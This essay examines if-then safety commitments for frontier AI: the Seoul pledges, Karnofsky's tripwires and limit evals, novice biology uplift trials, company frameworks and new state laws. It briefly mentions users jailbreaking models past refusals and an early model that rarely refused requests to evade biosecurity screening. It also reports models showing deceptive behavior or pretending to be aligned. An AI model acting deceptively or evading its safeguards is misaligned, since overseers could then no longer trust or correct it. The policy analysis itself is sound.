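On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Britain and South Korea had secured the commitments for the summit, and more organizations joined later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that the first sixteen included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, so the conditional promise had spread well beyond the few American and British laboratories that developed it.

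The companies numbered their commitments, and the conditional part is in II to IV.

- Commitment II: each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them.
- Commitment III: it explains how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within those thresholds.
- Commitment IV: it sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

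It is remarkable that sixteen competitors signed commitment IV. But how much it demands depends almost entirely on commitment II, which leaves most of the discretion to the companies, since nobody outside a company has to approve its thresholds. The companies agreed that they should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and respect relevant international agreements that their governments had joined. They should also take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".

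Two companies could have equally capable models, both able to guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, but set different thresholds. One sets its threshold at that ability. The other decides that the risk becomes intolerable only when a model can help design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. If neither has working safeguards, the first company has to hold its model back to keep its commitment, while the second can release its model without breaking its own.

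Common thresholds would have reduced this freedom, and governments took a step toward them at the same summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons. The agreement itself set no thresholds. Meanwhile, the companies were due to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

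The table compares what the scientists, Google DeepMind and the Seoul signatories proposed or promised.

| Text | Trigger | Response | Who is bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | A company finds a red-line capability in its model | Specific safety measures stated in advance | Companies that choose to make the promise | Independent scrutiny, by nobody named |
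| Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | The same for companies; capability milestones for governments | The same for companies; strict rules take effect automatically | Willing companies now, all frontier developers later | Regulators and outside auditors, once there are rules |
| IDAIS, March 2024 | A system that would cross one of five red lines | Governments prevent its development and use | Nobody yet; a proposal to governments | National regulators and an international audit |
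| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | An early warning evaluation shows a model nearing a critical level | A response plan, with a hold or further protocols if mitigations are late | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| UK government, Seoul, May 2024 | A severe risk reaches the company's own threshold | Mitigation, or no development or deployment if mitigation fails | Sixteen companies at first, voluntarily | Each company, with some disclosure to the public and governments |

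Half of what Bengio and his coauthors asked for in October was independent scrutiny, but companies largely left it out when they wrote their promises. In 2024 Google DeepMind was only "exploring" whether to alert outside bodies when a model set off its tests, and how to involve independent experts. At Seoul the companies promised in commitment VII to be open about how they carried out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They said they should still share the details they could not publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

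Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests how outsiders could use that promise. Before training a frontier model, a company could tell the public or its government when the training would start and end, how much computing power and what data it would use, how capable it expected the model to be, and whether it expected the model to approach a threshold. More computing power and data normally produce a more capable model, so officials would have a reason to ask questions if a company reported an enormous training run but predicted a modest result. They could also check afterward whether the company had given its testers the time and support it had promised.

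This would help outsiders notice a company that was careless or evasive about its own thresholds, but it would not show whether the thresholds were any good. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because the companies already have all of this information. But he expects them to consider much of it commercially sensitive, and commitment VII does not designate anyone else to decide whether they are right.

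## What are the parts of the if-then commitment set out in 2024?

When sixteen companies made safety promises at Seoul in May 2024, only three leading developers had published detailed frameworks. Later that year Holden Karnofsky wrote two papers for the Carnegie Endowment on what such a promise should contain. The September primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes a single commitment, from the danger it addresses to the response it requires. In the December paper, Karnofsky considers which other dangers deserve similar commitments.

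Karnofsky made up his own example for the Carnegie Endowment primer instead of quoting a company's policy, because commercial and legal aims can affect how a company words its promises. The example begins with a terrorist who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon but doesn't know how. An expert could perhaps guide this person remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. Few people have the expertise, and very few of those would want to help. If an AI model could give equally good advice, anyone with access to the model would have an expert adviser.

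One assumption here is that a trained person could make some biological weapons on a modest budget without hard-to-get materials. Karnofsky acknowledged that specialists disagree about this, and he mentioned that researchers were still testing whether remote advice would be enough.

### Where the tripwire sits

The tripwire capability in the example is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky suggested that the person would probably have a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

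The figures make the tripwire much easier to apply. Google DeepMind's first framework described a model capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert. If a model raised a novice's chances from 1 percent to 2, two teams could reasonably disagree about whether it met that description. With Karnofsky's figure, the model is clearly below the tripwire.

The 10 percent is the chance that one attempt succeeds, but the danger also depends on how many people try. A model that gave each user a 5 percent chance would fall below the tripwire but could still be disastrous if hundreds of would-be terrorists used it. Karnofsky also left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, though he cited the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. He recognized that the value of the commitment would depend on such details, and for the rest of the example he assumed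 a version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### From an impossible experiment to a quiz

The most direct way to test a model for this capability would be to recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. A control group would try without the model. Researchers would see whether the people with the model succeeded fairly often and did better than the control group.

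Nobody could responsibly run this experiment, but the practical tests are meant to estimate its result. The closest substitute is a laboratory study in which novices attempt tasks like the hardest parts of making a weapon, using something less dangerous, such as a pathogen that can't spread between people. Such studies are slow and expensive, and in 2024 most developers relied on simpler tests.

Researchers can also ask a human expert to play a future AI. Some participants exchange messages with the expert during the task, while others work alone. Researchers learn which steps are hardest and when advice helps most, though they don't directly test an existing model. They can then give a model the questions that participants asked and compare its answers with the expert's. The experiment also tests the original worry, because if a real expert can't guide novices through the work by text message,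 an AI with the same knowledge probably can't either.

The simplest tests are questions about chemistry and biology that a model answers by itself or helps a person answer. Even these can take a while when they involve people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice biology tasks over two months.

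### What a pass or a failure means

A model that can't answer ordinary questions about biology is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through months of laboratory work, so a poor score on a biology quiz is evidence that the model lacks the tripwire capability. A good score is much weaker evidence that it has the capability, since many people could pass the same quiz without being able to make a weapon.

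Developers could therefore take reassurance from quizzes only while their models did badly on them, and that period was ending when the primer appeared. In September 2024 Karnofsky thought even the best models were not close to the tripwire. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

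In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), Karnofsky suggested that every tripwire come with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that developers could in principle run within a year or so and use to make a decision. In the weapons example, the model would have to coach an amateur from start to finish through harmless work that is about as hard as making such a weapon.

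A team that knows what the limit eval involves can work out which abilities a model would need to pass it, then design tests of those abilities that are easier to run. If the model fails one of these tests, it would probably fail the limit eval too, which is evidence that it lacks the tripwire capability.

A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the capability, since success in a controlled exercise doesn't prove that the model would make a real attack more likely to succeed. But developers would have no harder practical test that could rule the capability out, so Karnofsky argued that they should assume a strong possibility that the model has it and put costly mitigations in place.

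Both inferences can go wrong. A task that looks like a prerequisite may not be one if the model can use a tool to get around its weakness. Testers may also fail to get the model's best performance, which is why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds. A developer knows that its protections must cover at least the abilities it has seen, but not how much further they need to go. Karnofsky proposed giving experienced researchers the time and resources to push the model as far as they could. A model can also score higher than its abilities warrant because it memorized similar problems during training. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping their questions and answers off the public web.

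In *AI #94*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) called limit evals "a true emergency button" and liked the idea of choosing a condition that every reasonable person could accept, though he still worried about acting only once the danger was fully present. That is a serious problem if a developer waits for the limit eval before doing anything, but Karnofsky intended the eval partly as a backstop, with easier tests giving earlier warnings.

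### A laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study much like the laboratory experiment that Karnofsky described. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modeled how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written protocol, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

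Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance. The people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

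By Karnofsky's example figures, these models were below the tripwire. Fewer than 10 percent of the novices succeeded even at the substitute tasks, and they did no better than the control group. The comparison is rough, since the study offered 156 hours of laboratory time, about four weeks of full-time work, while the terrorist in the example has six months. But a real weapon would involve more than these tasks.

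The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The novices' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a new trial might have a different result.

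The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A developer could not repeat a study like this before every release, so developers still need the quick tests, even though a good score on them now proves little.

### Room for error

Tests can miss an ability or come too late, so Karnofsky wanted the promised response to begin when results suggested that a model was fairly near the tripwire. Anthropic had tried to measure this safety buffer in effective compute. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer but does not specify its size.

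A larger buffer protects against bigger mistakes in testing, but it also makes developers restrict or delay harmless models more often. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024, it used a less disruptive way to handle some of these false alarms. It deliberately set a low bar on its misuse tests, which Claude 3 didn't reach. If a model did reach the bar, Anthropic would discuss the result with experts and read the transcripts closely to determine whether the danger was real or the threshold was too cautious.

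This is sensible when a company can take its time, but under commercial pressure the same discussion gives it a chance to explain away an unwelcome result.

### Safe deployment and secure weights

The "then" in Karnofsky's example restricts how the developer deploys and stores a model with the tripwire capability. The developer may deploy the model only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

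Both parts specify a result and leave the developer to decide how to achieve it. For deployment, developers usually start by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. That wasn't enough in 2024, because users could "jailbreak" models, or get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue. Developers can also add other AI systems that monitor requests and report harmful ones.

The developer can also try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. To do this before training, it has to find all the relevant material in an enormous collection of text, and if it misses some, it might have to repeat a very expensive training run to fix the mistake. Removing the material might also make the model worse at chemistry and biology in general. Methods for making a finished model forget were not yet well established when Karnofsky wrote.

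To check whether the safeguards meet the standard, a developer can use a "red team", a group of specialists who try to defeat them. In the primer's version, the red team certifies the safeguards only if it fails to get the dangerous behavior from the model. But a team can fail because it isn't skilled enough as well as because the safeguards are good, and testing for capabilities has a similar problem.

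Even so, outside testers do find weaknesses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organization's tests of OpenAI's model before its November release. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the separate biological filters were turned off. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the safeguards for public use had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have had no sign that the early version depended almost entirely on its filters to block those requests.

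Secure storage is necessary because anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals. Good security requires many separate practices, and a single weak one can make the others much less useful. Karnofsky referred developers to RAND's guidelines on how much protection they would need against different kinds of attackers. His example requires protection only from terrorists, though he also wanted if-then commitments to push companies toward security that could resist foreign intelligence services.

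A company that publishes its weights gives up both protections, because it can no longer control who has the model or what they do to it. Karnofsky saw a case for never openly releasing a model with the tripwire capability, but he didn't settle the matter. Open models help outside researchers study AI and let many more people build on it. He thought some risks might justify tighter security for private models but not the loss of those benefits.

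### Why the delay has to start early

If a developer can't provide these protections, the example commitment forbids it to deploy "or even store" the model until it can. The storage rule makes this much stricter than delaying a product launch, because a developer that trained its model until it clearly had the capability would already be storing weights it had promised not to store. To comply, it would have to stop training sooner, and Karnofsky expected the commitment to mean pausing further development once there were warning signs that the tripwire was near.

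The delay provision therefore depends heavily on the buffer. If the tests warn early enough, the company can pause while the model is still safe to store. Otherwise, it has to choose between deleting a very expensive model and breaking its promise.

The delay in the example has no time limit and ends when the protections are ready. That could be a very large sacrifice for a company with competitors close behind, and Karnofsky acknowledged that early commitments might include an escape clause.

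### Enforcement

Karnofsky treated enforcing the commitment as a separate question from designing it. A commitment with an excellent tripwire and suitable mitigations doesn't prevent a company from running the tests badly, interpreting the results too generously or installing the protections carelessly.

The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed the problem by keeping their boards informed and planning outside audits. When more people see the decisions, someone is more likely to notice a broken promise. But a company's board and staff share its commercial interests, and an audit is a weak check if the company can postpone it. Karnofsky thought that to succeed in the long run, if-then commitments would probably need qualified independent auditors and regulation. In 2024 he still thought it was too early for governments to require particular commitments, and his example timetable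 allowed a few years for the practices to mature.

An advantage of treating the design separately is that a company can adopt a commitment voluntarily and a regulator can later make the same commitment compulsory. This separation also means two companies with identical commitments could offer very different levels of safety.

### How to choose a tripwire

The weapons example covers a single danger, and in December Karnofsky asked which other dangers would justify such a burdensome promise. He noted that companies had published tripwires without explaining how they chose them. He didn't blame the companies, because thorough research could have taken years. He proposed five criteria for a good tripwire.

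1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause harm. If a company widely deployed a model that had it, without special protections, the model would add to the risks that society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could require difficult mitigations. If a quick, cheap measure would do, a company can adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
3. Without those mitigations, the potential damage is very high.
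4. The description is specific enough to help people design a limit eval.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

For the third criterion, Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe that would cost society more than $100 billion, a "substantial likelihood" of one that would cost more than $10 billion, or both. If those likelihoods were 1 percent and 10 percent respectively, for example, the expected damage would be at least $1 billion either way.

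These figures rest on the principle that mitigations should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits people lose when a company delays or restricts a useful model. A delay that prevented $1 billion in expected damage but cost society $2 billion in lost benefits would fail this test.

The damage also has to remain high after society has had a chance to respond. Karnofsky gave large-scale fraud using AI as an example of a harm that might not qualify, because the first incidents might lead banks to improve their defenses before the losses became too serious.

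Karnofsky and his collaborators based the dollar figures on rough estimates of the damage from each threat. Nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats, and he expected that judgments about likelihood, and about how much risk to tolerate, would always play a large part.

To apply the fifth criterion, Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some people already had, and imagined an AI using them through a computer, as a remote worker would. Mowshowitz thought this criterion was a mistake because nobody can reliably predict the order in which capabilities will arrive, and listing one that turns out to be distant takes very little effort. He is probably right about the effort of listing, but designing a limit eval for every distant danger would take much more work.

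### The six candidates

Karnofsky proposed six tripwires as a starting point for debate.

| Capability | What could go wrong | What a limit eval could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could make a weapon that causes a catastrophe | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help |
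| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programs to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | More countries could secretly develop advanced chemical or biological weapons | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally require top experts |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Rule-breakers could gain an advantage in elections, or money could buy more political power | Persuasion experts use AI to try to beat the best existing cost per changed vote |
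| Raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Large attacks on power or water systems, or theft of secrets and AI weights | Hacking specialists use the model against partners who have agreed to the test |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software flaws | Attackers could find flaws faster than defenders can fix them | Security researchers use the model and see whether they find many more flaws |
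| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | AI could improve too quickly for people to prepare for new dangers | The model attempts real research tasks, or the developer tracks whether progress speeds up |

The case for large damages is clearest for the two weapons tripwires, since a natural pandemic has already cost trillions of dollars. The limit eval for the second of these has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment. An American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to see how easily such weapons might spread.

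Karnofsky thought the case for the hacking tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others. The NotPetya attack in 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, so losses on this scale are possible. But many years had passed without a comparable attack, and an AI that could help attackers could also help defenders find and fix flaws first.

Persuasion does not fit the if-then form very well. A company could respond to a highly persuasive model by restricting its use for political campaigns, but then the people most willing to break the rules might be the only ones using it that way. Karnofsky thought it might sometimes be better to allow such use widely. Reaching this tripwire would therefore prompt a closer study of the model, and the company would still have to decide how to respond. That may be the honest approach to a poorly understood danger, but it loses much of the advantage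 of deciding in advance.

The AI research tripwire has the highest stakes. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar total cost, or if AI progress became dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. In 2024 the leading teams each had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and Karnofsky estimated that such a model could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. The precautions he suggested include security against the strongest spy agencies, a plan for detecting AI that seeks power for itself, and international coordination, which a company can't arrange alone.

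Mowshowitz objected that this tripwire would go off too late. He wanted an earlier one because the world would already be close to a runaway process by the time AI was dramatically accelerating its own development. The objection is strong because faster progress would also shorten the time between a warning and the next danger. A buffer could help, but it would have to be large enough for a pace of progress that nobody has experienced.

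### The weaknesses Karnofsky admitted

The science was very immature, and Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many of the tests and mitigations might look ill-conceived after another year or two of experience. He wrote that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, people shouldn't assume that if-then commitments would be ready to contain them.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended companies for publishing vague commitments. Nuclear regulators can calculate risks because they focus on a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, but AI has a much broader range of possible harms, and the models that worry people most don't exist yet. Mature risk management could take decades. He compared the early commitments to a "minimum viable product", a basic version of a product that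 a technology company releases quickly and then improves. He thought the realistic alternative was to do very little until the risks were clearer, so he urged critics to look at how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

There are good reasons to start with a rough policy, but the comparison with a product has limits. When an app fails, users complain and the company fixes it, whereas a failed safeguard against a biological weapon might become apparent only after an attack. A company can also revise a promise because it has become inconvenient, so frequent revisions are a good sign only if outsiders can tell which changes came from better evidence. Karnofsky observed that companies had made few public updates so far, and he again disclosed his financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI.

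He accepted that if-then commitments would not suit every risk. There may be no obvious place to put a tripwire for gradual harms, and a company can't test for a danger that nobody has imagined.

Karnofsky also didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. As a capability becomes cheaper to produce, more developers will have it, and it becomes less likely that all of them will follow the same rules. Regulation could have the same weakness if governments enforce it only in some places, because careful developers would then fall behind careless ones. Karnofsky argued that almost every way of reducing AI risk has this problem. That is true, but the problem is especially serious for a commitment whose last resort is for a developer to hold back its own best model.

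## What did the 2024 version add, and who took it up?

Most of the if-then commitment that Holden Karnofsky described in 2024 was already in METR's September 2023 proposal, which he had helped develop. His clearest additions were the limit eval and public criteria for choosing tripwires. Twelve companies had published policies of broadly this kind by 2025, and California, New York and the European Union have since made such policies part of their rules. But none of those rules specifies which capability should trigger which mitigation.

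### The two versions compared

The table sets the five components that METR wanted in a responsible scaling policy beside the parts that Karnofsky named a year later.

| METR, 2023 | Karnofsky, 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: observations showing that further scaling is or may be unsafe | Tripwire capability, with criteria for choosing it | New name; the criteria are new |
| Protections: safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risks | Mitigations: safe deployment and secure weights | Mostly a new name |
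| Evaluation: ways to catch early warning signs promptly | Tests from simple quizzes up to a limit eval, with a buffer | The limit eval is new |
| Response: readiness to pause | Delay to deployment, development or storage | Much the same |
| Accountability: checks on the developer and on changes to its policy | Enforcement, as a separate question | Less prominent |

METR asked each developer how much capability it could handle with its current protections, so the answer would vary between companies and over time. Karnofsky instead started with a capability and stated what must be in place before a developer stores or deploys a model that has it, so his version makes sense without a particular company in mind.

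The 2024 version was easier for a regulator to use. METR had described its policies as a first step for companies, "rather than designed for policymakers", while Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment offers its example to both companies and regulators. But Karnofsky did more to improve the drafting than to broaden the aims, since METR already hoped its proposal would lead to standards, outside audits and regulation, and the British government had published its own guidance in October 2023.

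Karnofsky also kept the tripwire separate from the tests for it. METR's "limits" were observations about dangerous capabilities, which could mean either an ability or a test result. Anthropic's first policy had set its autonomy threshold at passing half of a list of sample tasks. If those tasks had leaked into a model's training data, Anthropic would have had to change the threshold, whereas Karnofsky's scheme would have required changing only the test. Google DeepMind had already made the same distinction in May 2024, so he was mostly explaining existing good practice.

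The distinction has a drawback. METR (2024) pointed out in March that the right response to an alarming result is often to pause and build a more thorough test before paying for expensive protections. A developer under intense pressure could then design the new test to give the result it wants. A fixed tripwire doesn't prevent this, because outsiders must rely on the tests to tell whether a model has reached it.

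The criteria for choosing tripwires were a more substantial addition. Companies had agreed at Seoul to explain how they chose their thresholds, but Karnofsky gave reasons that outsiders could examine and reject, along with a rough scale of damage. A year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies still failed to provide measurable thresholds, clearly defined triggers for mitigation, or a transparent account of how a capability could lead to harm.

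METR's 2023 list has no equivalent of the limit eval. In its later policy, Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what its models can do, but that term describes how hard testers push the model, while a limit eval is defined by how hard the task is. A developer can get a model's best possible performance on a task that is much too easy to be a limit eval.

Karnofsky also hoped that people would discuss which capabilities make it too dangerous to release a model's weights for anyone to download, rather than debate whether open-weight models are good or bad. Some company policies now take roughly this approach, making the method of release part of the "if". OpenAI's policy calls for extra training during tests if the company plans to release the weights, since anyone who downloads them could do the same. Meta considers how it intends to release a model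 when testing it. Neither example shows that Karnofsky persuaded the company.

### Did accountability become a side question?

METR gave accountability the same standing as its other four components, but Karnofsky called it a separate question in September 2024 and set it aside entirely in December. He did this because he wanted a design that would work under different systems of enforcement.

METR had wanted developers to show that they wouldn't change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. The Carnegie Endowment primer, though, discusses only whether companies will carry out a commitment properly, not whether they might rewrite it. A company that rewrites a commitment can escape it without breaking it, which became an issue when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

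METR had also attached conditions to its suggested exception for developers with reckless rivals. A developer would first have to exhaust its other options, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. The primer's short escape clause omits these conditions, though Karnofsky referred readers to METR's wording.

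### What twelve companies wrote

Companies included accountability in their policies, at least on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in each of twelve published policies.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Mitigations for deployment | 12 |
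| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Only six policies include all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The thresholds and halts, which make a commitment conditional, are less common than general promises to oversee the policy and keep it up to date.

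METR's count shows whether a policy contains an element, but doesn't measure how much the company promises. NVIDIA counts as having conditions for halting development because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". G42's rule is much closer to Karnofsky's design. G42 must restrict deployment if it can't achieve the required deployment safeguards, and pause further work on the model's capabilities if it can't achieve the required security.

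Magic, which develops coding models and was still behind the frontier, promised to write more detailed conditional commitments once its models became more capable. If one of them scores above 50 percent on a public programming benchmark, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned mitigations to its policy before substantial further development. If the evaluations aren't ready, it must stop development until they are. This spares a small company from designing elaborate tests too early, though a programming score may be a poor guide to when a model could help with a biological weapon.

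The promises about accountability vary just as much. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had worked. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is safe to release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers listed independent oversight among the basic requirements companies were failing to meet.

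Most of the policies appeared within a few months. METR compared only three in 2024 but counted twelve by March 2025, just after the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul. The count was still twelve in December, by which time twenty companies had made the Seoul promise. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also compares several companies' thresholds and promised responses, so reading the policies this way had become common.

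Chinese companies made looser promises. Seventeen of them committed in 2024 to define "realistic" baselines for safety risks and to manage those risks throughout development, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) identifies a closer parallel to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in a Chinese governance framework that also covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The overlap suggests some agreement about which dangers matter, but not about when a developer should stop.

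### A treaty with no fixed tripwire

Others wanted governments to make the conditional promise. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), a forum post linking to a November essay in TIME, proposes that countries agree in advance to stop AI development that comes too close to a loss of human control. The essay takes the term "if-then commitments" from Bengio and colleagues' paper in *Science*, so the proposal has a documented source other than Karnofsky's work.

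The case for a treaty depended on uncertainty about timing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, as posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that there could be another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind modern language models. AGI might then be only a few months of training away, and governments would need to have the rules ready.

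But the essay doesn't define the tripwire. AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere would decide how close was too close. One reader objected that an essay claiming to have a solution shouldn't leave the crucial details to others. The objection is fair, although government institutes may be better placed than companies to choose a strict threshold. They would still need criteria for choosing it, such as those Karnofsky published a month later.

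The proposal also assumes that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would want to verify one another's compliance, but they could want this without having a reliable way to do it. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* asked how they would verify compliance, and whether the plan meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop in time.

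Around the same time, a group of prominent figures proposed a "blueprint" for AI policy that would pair conditions in society with possible government responses. The newsletter Transformer described it as strikingly similar to if-then commitments. The blueprint's conditions included demonstrated harms as well as capabilities, so it could also cover damage nobody had thought to test for.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses the form more provocatively. It supposes that someone in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if models showed deceptive behavior or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. People can easily choose a trigger once they know the result, so the exercise doesn't show what anyone would have promised. But it does make old warning signs harder to explain away, which was one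 of Yudkowsky's concerns in 2017.

### Precursory capabilities

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to bring early indicators back into the formal scheme. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines them as smaller skills that a model needs before it can have a dangerous capability. Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix had introduced the idea in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) with the example of emptying a vault, which requires several simpler skills, such as getting through a locked door.

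Pistillo and Stix placed these skills on a gradient leading to the dangerous capability. A developer that found one in a model would tell a government AI institute before deployment. The institute would guard the information more carefully if the skill was close to the dangerous capability. It could also alert institutes in other countries if their security was good enough.

Pistillo then proposed using the skills as tripwires in company policies. He argued that existing thresholds were too loose, since observers could reasonably disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon in OpenAI's framework. Standards bodies would instead agree on a list of precursory skills for each danger, and every company would use it. If a model had a skill that companies had agreed to treat as a trigger, its developer would have to pause unless it could make a convincing safety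 case.

Pistillo acknowledged that this might not work. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, and experts might never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe. He suggested that companies start with whatever they could agree on through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and let the standards bodies refine it. He also cited an estimate that companies had less than a 20 percent chance of producing highly reliable safety cases, and would probably not pause if they failed. He therefore proposed introducing that part of the plan gradually.

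Another difficulty is that a precursory skill is necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous capability, so a model that has the skill may still be far from dangerous. A company that applied its strictest mitigations as soon as a model showed such a skill would restrict many harmless models. The skills seem better suited to triggering closer testing and a report to the authorities.

In 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone had drawn similar links between milestones, but they wanted their canaries to start a public debate. Pistillo was looking for skills that led to a specific danger and would trigger a company's response. He doesn't cite their paper, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Karnofsky's influence is clearer, because Pistillo cites him for both "tripwire capabilities" and the expectation that formal standards would follow.

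### How Karnofsky's timetable turned out

The Carnegie Endowment primer included an example of how events might unfold after September 2024. Karnofsky didn't present it as a firm forecast, but readers can compare it with what happened.

| Step in the example | Suggested timing | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More companies and other institutions publish voluntary commitments | The first one to two years | Twelve companies had policies by March 2025 |
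| Formal standards and outside audits become more important | Starting in one to two years | The EU Code provides a shared outline; California and New York left compulsory audits out of their final laws |
| Governments regulate on the basis of commitments that have proved practical | Perhaps after two years or so | California's law took effect in January 2026; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |

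Regulation arrived roughly when Karnofsky had suggested, or slightly earlier, but without the mature audits he had expected to come first. An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the delay would have given a very young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also left audits out of its final law.

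The new laws do match another part of the primer. Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments, so he suggested that they give companies incentives to write their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that California's law and the EU Code both use company frameworks. By August 2025, METR had in turn drawn mainly on the EU Code to draft a sample framework for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

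### What the three sets of rules require

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers of such models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must:

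- write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations and respond to safety incidents;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model;
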